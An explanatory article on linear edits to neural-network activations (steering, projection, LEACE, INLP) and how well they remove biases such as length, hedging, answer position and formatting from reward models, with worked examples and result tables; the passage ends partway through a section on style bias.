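# Which model behaviours can be removed by linear edits to internal representations

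## Linear edits and what it means to remove a behaviour

A linear edit changes a neural network's behaviour without retraining it. While the network runs, the edit either adds a fixed vector to its internal state or removes the component of that state along a chosen direction, and the later layers compute from the result. Researchers have tried such edits on reward models (which score other models' answers) that favour long answers, chat models that flatter users or refuse harmless requests, word vectors that encode gender stereotypes, and models that answer medical questions incorrectly. Some of these faults almost disappear, while others shrink, persist or are replaced by a new fault. The arithmetic is nearly the same each time, so most of the difference must come from how a network stores a property and how its later layers use it.

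### Activations and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each token at every layer. That vector is the activation. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the rule that links one layer to the next as

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ),

where r(ℓ) is the vector on arrival at layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is the layer's own contribution. The running total is the residual stream. Layers read from it and add to it but never overwrite it, so a vector that an editor adds at layer 10 is still present at layer 30 unless some layer in between adds its opposite. After the last layer a single matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores settle the next word.

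A direction is a unit vector p in the same space, and the dot product p·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. The idea that a direction might represent a recognisable concept goes back to word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) restates the classic observation that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", as though the same vector represented a change of gender for any word.

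The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to whole networks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the usual claim into two parts, that every feature lies along a line and that the activation is a sparse sum of such features. People don't always mean the same thing by the hypothesis, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses.

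Why should a deep, nonlinear system store anything so simply? Saurez and colleagues argue from the architecture. Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, do so through matrices, and the final readout is a matrix too. A matrix responds to a feature only through a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A feature that the network reads in this way must therefore sit in the same subspace in every context, or the matrix would miss it. To test the point they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the final matrix with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states managed about 20%. On some random restarts an orderly circular structure appeared anyway, and in exactly those runs the probe succeeded. (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins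 of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear features to the training objective and gradient descent instead.)

The argument covers only information that a linear map can extract. Ordinary transformers also contain nonlinear blocks between their attention steps, and the theorem does not rule out that these blocks can use information not encoded in any single direction. This limitation also affects every later point.

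The days of the week are the best-known exception to the hypothesis's claim that features are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, arrange the seven days in order around a circle. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use such circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so deleting only one collapses it to a line on which days from opposite arcs land close together. Deleting both removes the information about which day it is, so an editor who knows about the plane containing the circle can still edit the weekdays linearly.

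### The edits

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes the activations away from the property. The most common choice of v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compute a direction for answer length this way from correct answers and wordier versions of them, then scale it to unit norm.

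The recipe is mathematically justified as well as convenient. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine map (a matrix plus a constant) that makes the average activation of toxic text, for example, match that of harmless text while changing the activations as little as possible in the least-squares sense. They found that this map simply adds the difference in means. However, they apply it only to the toxic examples, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector to every example, which leaves the gap between the two averages unchanged.

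Projection subtracts from each activation its own component along a direction p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α to 1 removes the component entirely, and a value between 0 and 1 shrinks it. To delete several directions at once, an editor first makes them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, because otherwise the edit would subtract their overlap twice. The procedure keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, and rescales the result to length one. It then does the same for each remaining direction, subtracting whatever lies along the earlier ones.

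Steering and projection can have completely different effects. Fein and colleagues edit the activation h in a reward model just before its last step, the dot product w·h. Steering there adds the same amount, α(w·v), to every answer's score, so the ranking doesn't change. Projection changes the score more for answers whose activations extend further along p, so the ranking can change.

The goal of linear concept erasure is to edit activations so that no linear classifier can predict a property from them better than a classifier that ignores them. In 2023, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a class is its score at the class average, and under any convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that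 average score. If the class averages coincide, always outputting the score at the shared average does at least as well as the classifier.

Plenty of affine maps make the averages coincide, including the useless one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects there, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property with difference in means δ, overall mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the whole operation comes to

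h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Like perpendicular projection along δ, the edit subtracts a multiple of δ, but the size of that multiple depends on how the coordinates vary together. This makes the edit an oblique projection and lets it preserve features that a perpendicular projection would remove. Perpendicular projection along the difference in means also equalises the averages when applied at full strength to the data used to compute them, but it changes the representations more.

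*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds exactly on the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on other data. An auditor who trains a linear probe on the fitting data learns nothing from an AUROC of 0.5, because the eraser's construction forces that result. The guarantee also applies to the population as a whole, so the property may remain linearly readable within a subgroup, such as patients with the same diagnosis in one of the paper's chest X-ray experiments. Nor does it limit nonlinear probes, which can use differences in spread or shape between classes with the same average.

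Even a linear layer can reveal the removed property if its output is used to choose among several classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant. The property is present in two diagonally opposite clusters, so no straight line separates the points that have it from those that don't. A classifier with four output classes can still identify the quadrant, and therefore the property. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with only two outputs cannot recover the property this way, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

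Before LEACE the standard method was iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced. It runs as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Treat the classifier's weight vector as a direction and project it out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains. It will usually still succeed, less well, along a perpendicular direction.
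4. Repeat until no classifier beats a guess at the majority class.

On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier could at first tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still scored 85.0% on the same edited vectors, so they retained information about gender bias that the linear classifier could not use.

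INLP's loop removes more than it has to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reran the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference in means, which gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed less of the rest of the space. Belrose and colleagues compared INLP with LEACE on part of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) in BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the activations and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

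### Why one vector might work on every input

Erasure theorems describe what a classifier can read from an activation. What the network then does is a separate matter, and the standard tool for it is a first-order approximation. Let f be a score for the behaviour, such as the reward for an answer or the log-odds of a refusal. For a small push,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α∇f(h)·v.

The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes as each coordinate of h changes. For a full set of output scores, the Jacobian, a matrix of these rates, replaces the gradient. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jacobian to express the effect of steering. Projection at full strength adds −(p·h)p to h, so f changes by about −(p·h)∇f(h)·p.

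The gradient depends on h, so one fixed vector works across inputs only if ∇f(h)·v keeps its sign and rough size from one input to the next. If f is linear, as in the last step of a reward model, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula is exact. Neither is guaranteed many layers before the output. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses Taylor's theorem to bound the error. To get one vector per behaviour, it fits a single matrix to the derivatives at many sample inputs. The best least-squares fit is their average, which approximates the individual derivatives well only if they are similar.

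Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) show in *Spokes, not a Ring* that equal steps along a path that looks smooth can change a model's output by very different amounts. They fitted a curve through the seven weekday activations at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and moved along it in equal steps. The output barely changed near each weekday but changed fast between them, and the norm of the Jacobian had seven minima, one at each day. An α chosen by testing edits near Wednesday would therefore have a larger effect halfway to Thursday.

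The effect can also have the wrong sign. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence that steering vectors that help on average have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some individual inputs. Fein and colleagues refer to the same approximation when they call projection a "first-order" fix. They class a reward-model bias as low in complexity if this fix suffices and high if it doesn't.

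### A worked example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show what an edit can damage. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by w·h, where h is the answer's internal representation and w = (2, 1), and that length is represented along b = (1, 0). Each unit of length then wrongly adds 2 points to the score. Projecting out b sets the first coordinate of h to zero, so length no longer adds anything.

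The edit's effect on quality depends on the direction that represents quality. If that direction is (0, 1), a unit of quality adds 1 point to the score both before and after the edit. If it is (0.8, 0.6), a unit adds 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 points before the edit. Projection leaves (0, 0.6), which adds only 0.6. The edit removes length bias in both cases, but in the second the model also loses most of its ability to reward good answers. In general, a feature along q loses (w·p)(p·q) points per unit, which is the weight on the deleted direction p times the overlap between p and q. Here the loss is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures damage similarly, as the change f·(x − h) along every other meaningful direction f when an edit moves an activation from h to x.

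Whether the loss occurs depends more on the data than on the angle between the two directions. If length and quality vary independently across the answers used to fit the eraser, LEACE produces the oblique map that sends the length direction (1, 0) to zero and leaves the quality direction (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, so quality keeps all 2.2 points.

Now suppose that longer answers also tend to be better, by half a unit of quality for each unit of length. The difference in means between long and short answers then points along b + 0.5q, and any erasure must send that combination to zero. If quality keeps its 2.2 points, length must end up with −1.1, so the longer of two equally good answers now scores lower. He et al. prove a general theorem of this kind: when a task and an unwanted attribute are associated in the data, no edit can keep a linear signal for the task while making the attribute linearly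 unreadable both overall and among cases with the same task label. This is a good reason to build a direction from matched pairs of long and short answers that differ as little as possible except in length.

### What "removed" can mean

In the example, removing length meant that the score no longer depended on it. Papers on linear edits use "remove" in at least three senses, and success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

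A property is *unreadable* if nobody can recover it from the edited activations. LEACE makes a property unreadable to linear readers on the data it was fitted to, but steering that adds one vector to every activation never does. Making a property unreadable is not always desirable. Singh and colleagues observe that a model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text, since whatever it did to avoid toxicity relied on the distinction.

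A property is *unused* if the output no longer depends on it. Belrose and colleagues tested whether LLaMA 7B uses part of speech by erasing it at every layer and measuring how well the model still predicted text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, a control needed to separate the effect of losing grammatical information from the general damage of editing the representations. The layers where a property is easiest to read may not be the layers where erasing it does the most harm. In BERT, linear probes read part of speech best from the earlier layers, but erasing it from a single layer did the most harm at layer 11 of 12.

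A behaviour is *lastingly absent* if it stays away when the prompts or subject matter change and after further training. Braun reports that steering vectors often carry over poorly when the prompt changes. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that the weights of a two-layer linear network can be changed so that every output stays the same, but a single step of gradient descent on a given batch then produces any desired outputs on a chosen set of test inputs. The proof requires a wide enough hidden layer and some technical conditions, and it doesn't show that training ever leaves a real model in such a state. It does show that no test of outputs alone, however thorough, can establish that a behaviour will stay away after the next update.

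### How a behaviour can resist

Entanglement is the kind of resistance seen in the worked example. The unwanted direction overlaps with a useful one, or the two properties occur together in the data, so the edit removes both. An oblique projection can often handle overlapping directions. Properties that occur together in the data are harder to separate, because the examples don't show where one ends and the other begins.

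A behaviour can also spread over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their many rounds of projection that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. That count is probably too high, because one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well. For a yes-or-no property, the theorem on averages shows that removing one direction is always enough to block them on the fitting data. Spreading defeats an edit in a different way, as a small example shows.

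Suppose the behaviour comes from the activation (1, 0) on half of the relevant prompts and from (0, 1) on the other half, while neutral prompts sit at (0, 0). The difference in means points along (1, 1). Projecting it out moves the two kinds of prompt to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their average is now (0, 0), the same as for neutral prompts, so erasure has succeeded by its own standard. But a later layer that responds to any positive coordinate still responds at half its former strength, so the behaviour persists in a weaker form even though a linear probe would no longer detect it.

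Finally, a property can be clearly readable along a direction v that has little effect on the output, so that ∇f(h)·v in the first-order formula is close to zero. Gupta and colleagues found that, on the weekday circle, mention of an early hour shifts a weekday's activation slightly towards the day before, and a late hour shifts it towards the day after. The shift is systematic but at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed activations along the circle, the hour that the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" hardly changed. A push of the same size along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. An editor who chose a direction by readability alone would have chosen the wrong one, and might have concluded that linear edits are ineffective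 for time of day.

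## Length, hedging, answer position and style in reward models

Linear edits are most likely to work in reward models, because they can be applied to the last activation before the score, where no later layer can alter their effect. Developers use the scores to train chat models or to choose among draft answers, so a reward model's bias towards long or confident answers carries over to the trained model or the chosen draft. Fein and colleagues measured several such biases in five reward models and tried to remove most of them by projection.

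They edit the last token's activation just before the reward head, which computes the score. When the head is a dot product w·h, a line of algebra shows what projection amounts to:

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

After projection, the model gives the same scores as an unedited model with a different weight vector in its head. The edit changes the weight of each feature in the score, but not what the network computed about the answer. Projection can therefore cancel a bonus for length, but it can't make a model detect an error that the activation contains no information about.

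Skywork developed three of the five models, using the same training pipeline on different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Llama version led the public ranking on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, when the paper appeared. AllenAI-Llama-8B also starts from Llama 3.1. The fifth model, DeBERTa, is older and is named after its underlying network. For most of the biases, Fein and colleagues computed directions from about 500 to 1,200 questions per dataset and tested the edit on the remaining questions.

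One classification of reward-model biases lists length, hedging and answer position as low in complexity, and sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles as high. The labels are based on the results of editing the model, so they can't explain those results, and the same bias may need a different label in another reward model.

### Length

To separate length from correctness, Fein and colleagues built triplets of answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect solution from the attempts. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping its final answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

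Because the length direction compares verbose and concise versions of the same correct solutions, neither difficulty nor correctness should contribute much to it.

The test measures how often the reward model scores a correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose version. A model whose scores did not depend on length would do equally well on both.

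| Reward model | Concise correct preferred, before → after (%) | Verbose correct preferred, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |

The edit worked best on AllenAI-Llama-8B. Padding a correct solution lowered accuracy by 25 points before the edit and by 6.4 points afterwards, with no loss on concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B started with the smallest gap, 7.5 points, and still has a gap of 5.5. Its change in accuracy on verbose solutions is not statistically significant.

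The edit lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions by 37 points, and this also counts as a success. DeBERTa's accuracy on concise solutions is 49.5%, about chance. In the verbose comparison, the correct solution is usually far longer than the incorrect one, so a model that can't do maths but favours long answers will pick it most of the time. Removing that cue brought DeBERTa's accuracy back near chance. A lower benchmark score after an edit doesn't always mean damage, since the score may have depended on the bias.

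The four newer models have the opposite bias and penalise long solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated the preference data to stop reward models from favouring verbosity. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training models on different data.

The newer models also probably do not penalise length itself. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench2, they tend to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between reward and length of 0.267 to 0.465. The direction in this experiment comes from short solutions with padding added, which differ from answers that are long because they cover more.

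### Hedging and stated confidence

The contrast for hedging uses two versions of each answer, one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other beginning "The answer is". Fein and colleagues say a sound reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged incorrect answers and direct incorrect answers.

All five models departed from this ranking. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one wasn't. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time, well below chance. Projecting out the hedging direction raised this to 68.1%, and the penalty across the five models fell to about zero on average, ranging from −3.6 to 1.8 points.

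The edit also weakened a preference that the models ought to keep, for direct correct answers over hedged correct ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions where it ranked the correct answer first, and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. It therefore penalised hedging almost equally whether or not it could answer the question. After the edit, the two figures were 65.4% and 33.7%.

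Fein and colleagues count this as an improvement because the preference for a direct answer now depends on whether the reward model itself can identify the correct one. The pattern holds in nearly every combination of model and dataset. But by their own ranking, a direct correct answer should never score below a hedged one, and after the edit it scores lower on roughly a quarter to almost half of the questions that a model gets right. Projection removed the blanket penalty, which had obscured a fairly weak signal of the model's own uncertainty.

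A related experiment shows how much the strength of an edit matters. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the end of each answer and recorded which statement gave the correct answer its highest reward score. They correlated this with whether the reward model could identify the correct answer when no statement was attached. A higher correlation means better calibration, because the model scores high confidence highest on questions it can answer and low confidence highest on the others. They projected out one direction for each confidence level, at three strengths.

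| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the edit more than doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B, making it the best-calibrated model in the table, but reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's calibration by almost two thirds. Fein and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated model's response to confidence statements partly reflects whether it can identify the correct answer, so deleting the whole component also deletes useful information. In a model that rewards high confidence either way, the component contains less of this information.

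The collapse at α = 1.5 follows from the formula. Subtracting 1.5 times a component leaves −0.5 times that component, which reverses any preference along that direction. Anyone applying the edit therefore has to choose α separately for each model, using questions with known answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the best of the three strengths brought no real gain.

### Answer position

Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for the same fault by moving the correct answer through positions A to D and measuring accuracy at each. They summarised the result as the standard deviation of the four accuracies, which is zero if position makes no difference. They projected out directions for all four positions together.

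This worked on every dataset for DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option. The spread fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on the multiple-choice maths problems and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA, whose wrong options are designed to be believable.

The spreads of the newer models changed much less. AllenAI-Llama-8B's spread fell from 10.8 to 7.9 points on the maths problems but rose from 6.1 to 7.5 on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B started with the second-largest spread on the maths problems, 17.2 points, which fell to 16.0. Skywork-Llama-8B's spreads changed by at most 0.1 points.

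Results were just as uneven when the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list. The measure here was the gap in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and listing it last. DeBERTa's gap fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points on the maths problems but only from 19.1 to 18.2 on MMLU. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on the maths problems fell from 24.3 to 19.1, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap on MMLU grew from 3.3 to 5.5.

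Fein and colleagues nevertheless classify position as a low-complexity bias. That fits DeBERTa in the lettered format, but for the newer models the evidence supports only a slight reduction in position bias on some datasets.

A linear classifier could detect the answer's position in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with an AUROC of 0.889, so poor readability doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that two faults can produce the same spread in accuracy. A model may add a bonus to any answer in a certain position, and new weights in the head can cancel that bonus. Or it may be worse at recognising the correct answer when that answer comes late in a list. In that case the activation lacks the information needed for a correct score, and no change to the head can supply it.

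### What the edits cost in general use

An edit that fixes one fault might make a reward model worse at other things. RewardBench2 tests whether a model scores good answers above bad ones across safety, reasoning and chat. The five models averaged 70.1% before editing and 69.3% after the edits that lowered scores most. In their statistical test, Fein and colleagues treated any loss of less than 5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. The actual losses were smaller, and among the newer models the largest from a single edit was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B after the length edit.

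Accuracy on such benchmarks depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. When Fein and colleagues projected the position directions out of Skywork-Qwen-8B, its accuracy stayed at about 85%, but the average gap between good and bad answers shrank from 10.68 to 6.94 points. Developers usually train a chat model to maximise reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect on the trained model as dividing β by c. If the edit shrank every gap in the same proportion, it would have the same effect as making β about one and a half times as large. A developer who switched to the edited reward model without lowering β would then get a chat model that is less biased but also closer to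 its starting point.

Training can also shift the problem elsewhere: Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a chat model's answers but made it overconfident.

The hedging direction came from short factual questions, but the edit also shifted preferences towards answers expressing more uncertainty on RewardBench2, as intended. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which the edit changed a reward model's preferred answer and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the originally preferred ones 2.40.

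The effect of editing the length direction is harder to judge. On RewardBench2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. In the second model, the edit had removed a penalty on long answers, which raised their rewards. The edit would seem to have made the bias worse if judged by this correlation alone. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, which is a serious weakness in a measure of length bias.

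### Length within a prompt and across prompts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct length bias without touching a model's activations. They write the score of an answer x as a true reward plus a term that depends only on its length |x|:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|).

To estimate b, they plot reward against length for a large batch of scored answers and fit a smooth curve whose value at each length depends mostly on answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve from the original reward to get the corrected reward. The calculation takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues combined the method with a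 fixed penalty per character.

The method assumes that answers' average true quality is the same at every length. If longer answers really are better on average, the curve includes their advantage and the subtraction removes it. Linear erasure has the same problem when length and quality are correlated in the data.

Correcting for length can also create a length bias when the batch contains answers to many prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to each of two answers to an easy question, which are 100 and 120 words long, and 2 points to each of two answers to a hard question, which are 300 and 320 words long. Length makes no difference to reward within either question, but over all four answers reward falls by about 0.01 points per word. Correcting for that trend gives the 120-word answer 0.2 points more than the 100-word one. Huang and colleagues fit a curve rather than a line, but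 with thousands of questions whose answers overlap in length, the curve would follow much the same trend.

Fein and colleagues compared calibration and projection in best-of-64 selection, where a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Length bias affects the choice only if reward depends on length among the 64 answers to the same prompt. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as Huang and colleagues designed it to do. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.10 before correction, 0.116 after calibration and 0.035 after projection.

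On the maths problems, calibration gave the four newer models a preference for long answers. Their correlations between length and score within a question were all between −0.03 and 0.03 before calibration, and between 0.07 and 0.15 after it. One would expect this if harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores, as in the example. Projection left the correlations within 0.013 of zero for all five models. It probably avoids the problem because its direction comes from comparing answers to the same question, so differences between questions cancel.

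The table below shows the quality of the answers the reward models picked. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the answers the unedited model picked, adjusted statistically for length, so 50% means no change. The maths figures are the percentage of picked answers that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, projection | AlpacaEval, calibration | Maths, no edit | Maths, projection | Maths, calibration |
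|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Projection raised average maths accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in either direction, which is unsurprising since length had little effect on their choices on these problems before projection. For modern reward models, the main advantage of projection here is that it does no harm, whereas calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points.

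AllenAI-Llama-8B is also the exception on AlpacaEval, where projection made its choices significantly worse. It was the only model that favoured shorter answers within a prompt, with a correlation of −0.061. The edit almost removed this correlation, bringing it to −0.011, but the selected answers lost more often than they won.

The way the direction was built may explain this result. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues used the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without checking that the long and short answers were equally good. A small model wrote the answers. If its long answers tended to ramble or repeat themselves, the direction would contain some information about quality, and removing the direction would remove that information too. They don't test this explanation, but the result does show that a correlation near zero doesn't prove a reward model is better.

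### Edits inside the network

A projection at the final layer needs a separate direction for each bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) instead edits individual neurons throughout the network and addresses five biases together: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

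Their method estimates what the reward would be if two answers had the same amount of each feature. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they correlate every neuron's activation with each of the five features and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores an answer, they fix each selected neuron at its median value from those examples. Holding some coordinates constant is an affine map, so this counts as a linear edit, although the later layers respond to it nonlinearly. An automated search determined how many neurons to fix for each bias, arriving at 1.7% of all neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX.

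Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers, to compare their neuron edit with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The correct answer has richer formatting on the easy questions, and the incorrect answer does on the hard ones. Calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy on hard questions from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut its accuracy on easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%, because the model went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. The neuron edit changed both figures by no more than a point. For GRM, it raised accuracy on hard questions from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered accuracy on easy ones by half a point.

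The neuron edit's avoidance of a trade-off is less impressive because the edit changed so little. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer is shorter, it improved FsfairX by 0.09 points, compared with 8 points for calibration. When the better answer had fewer paragraphs, both reward models did slightly worse after the neuron edit, even though paragraph count was one of its targets. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different biases interfere with one another.

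The reported effects were larger on chat models trained from the edited models' judgements. With GRM as the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% without the edit to 41.9% with it. The share of training pairs in which GRM scored the longer answer higher fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, so weaker length bias may have contributed. With FsfairX, the win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but the share of pairs in which the longer answer scored higher was 63.2% before the edit and 63.4% after it. FsfairX's bias towards bold text also grew slightly. The improvement with FsfairX therefore didn't come from a smaller bias towards length or bold text in the training data.

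Editing earlier layers can also go badly wrong, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found with Markdown formatting in *SteerRM*. They took 500 answers with and without Markdown, computed the difference in mean activations at each layer they edited, and subtracted it from every activation. Average accuracy on RM-Bench fell from around 70% to between 47.6% and 59.5% for six reward models, including AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 70.1% to 59.5%. The edit reversed the formatting bias of an earlier Skywork model, whose accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy questions and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones.

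Sun and colleagues blame entanglement, arguing that the difference in means contains information about quality as well as format. Their method also removes much of the same information repeatedly, because it subtracts a full difference at successive layers. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, and the next layer's vector already contains much of what the previous edit removed. A single projection at the final layer can't accumulate in this way, and Fein and colleagues' length edit lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score by only 1.9 points, though on a different benchmark and for a different bias.

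Sun and colleagues instead recommend using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild an activation from a few items in a large dictionary of learned features. They set to zero the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to Markdown. The autoencoder's encoding step is nonlinear, so this isn't strictly a linear edit. It raised accuracy on hard questions by an average of 7.3 points and lowered accuracy on easy ones by 5.1. Some loss on the easy questions is unavoidable, because formatting helps identify the correct answer there. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition, but their experiment can't establish this because it compares the method only with repeated subtraction.

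### Style

The last bias that Fein and colleagues report is a preference for text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Preference data often contains answers written by such models, and a reward model might learn to recognise their phrasing. To measure this, they first compute how likely a language model m finds an answer y to a prompt x, per byte of text:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

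A high value may only mean that the text is ordinary, since most models find ordinary text likely. They therefore subtract the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

A positive result means that the answer is more typical of model m than of the rest of the panel. Fein and colleagues correlated this result with reward over 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to real users' prompts.

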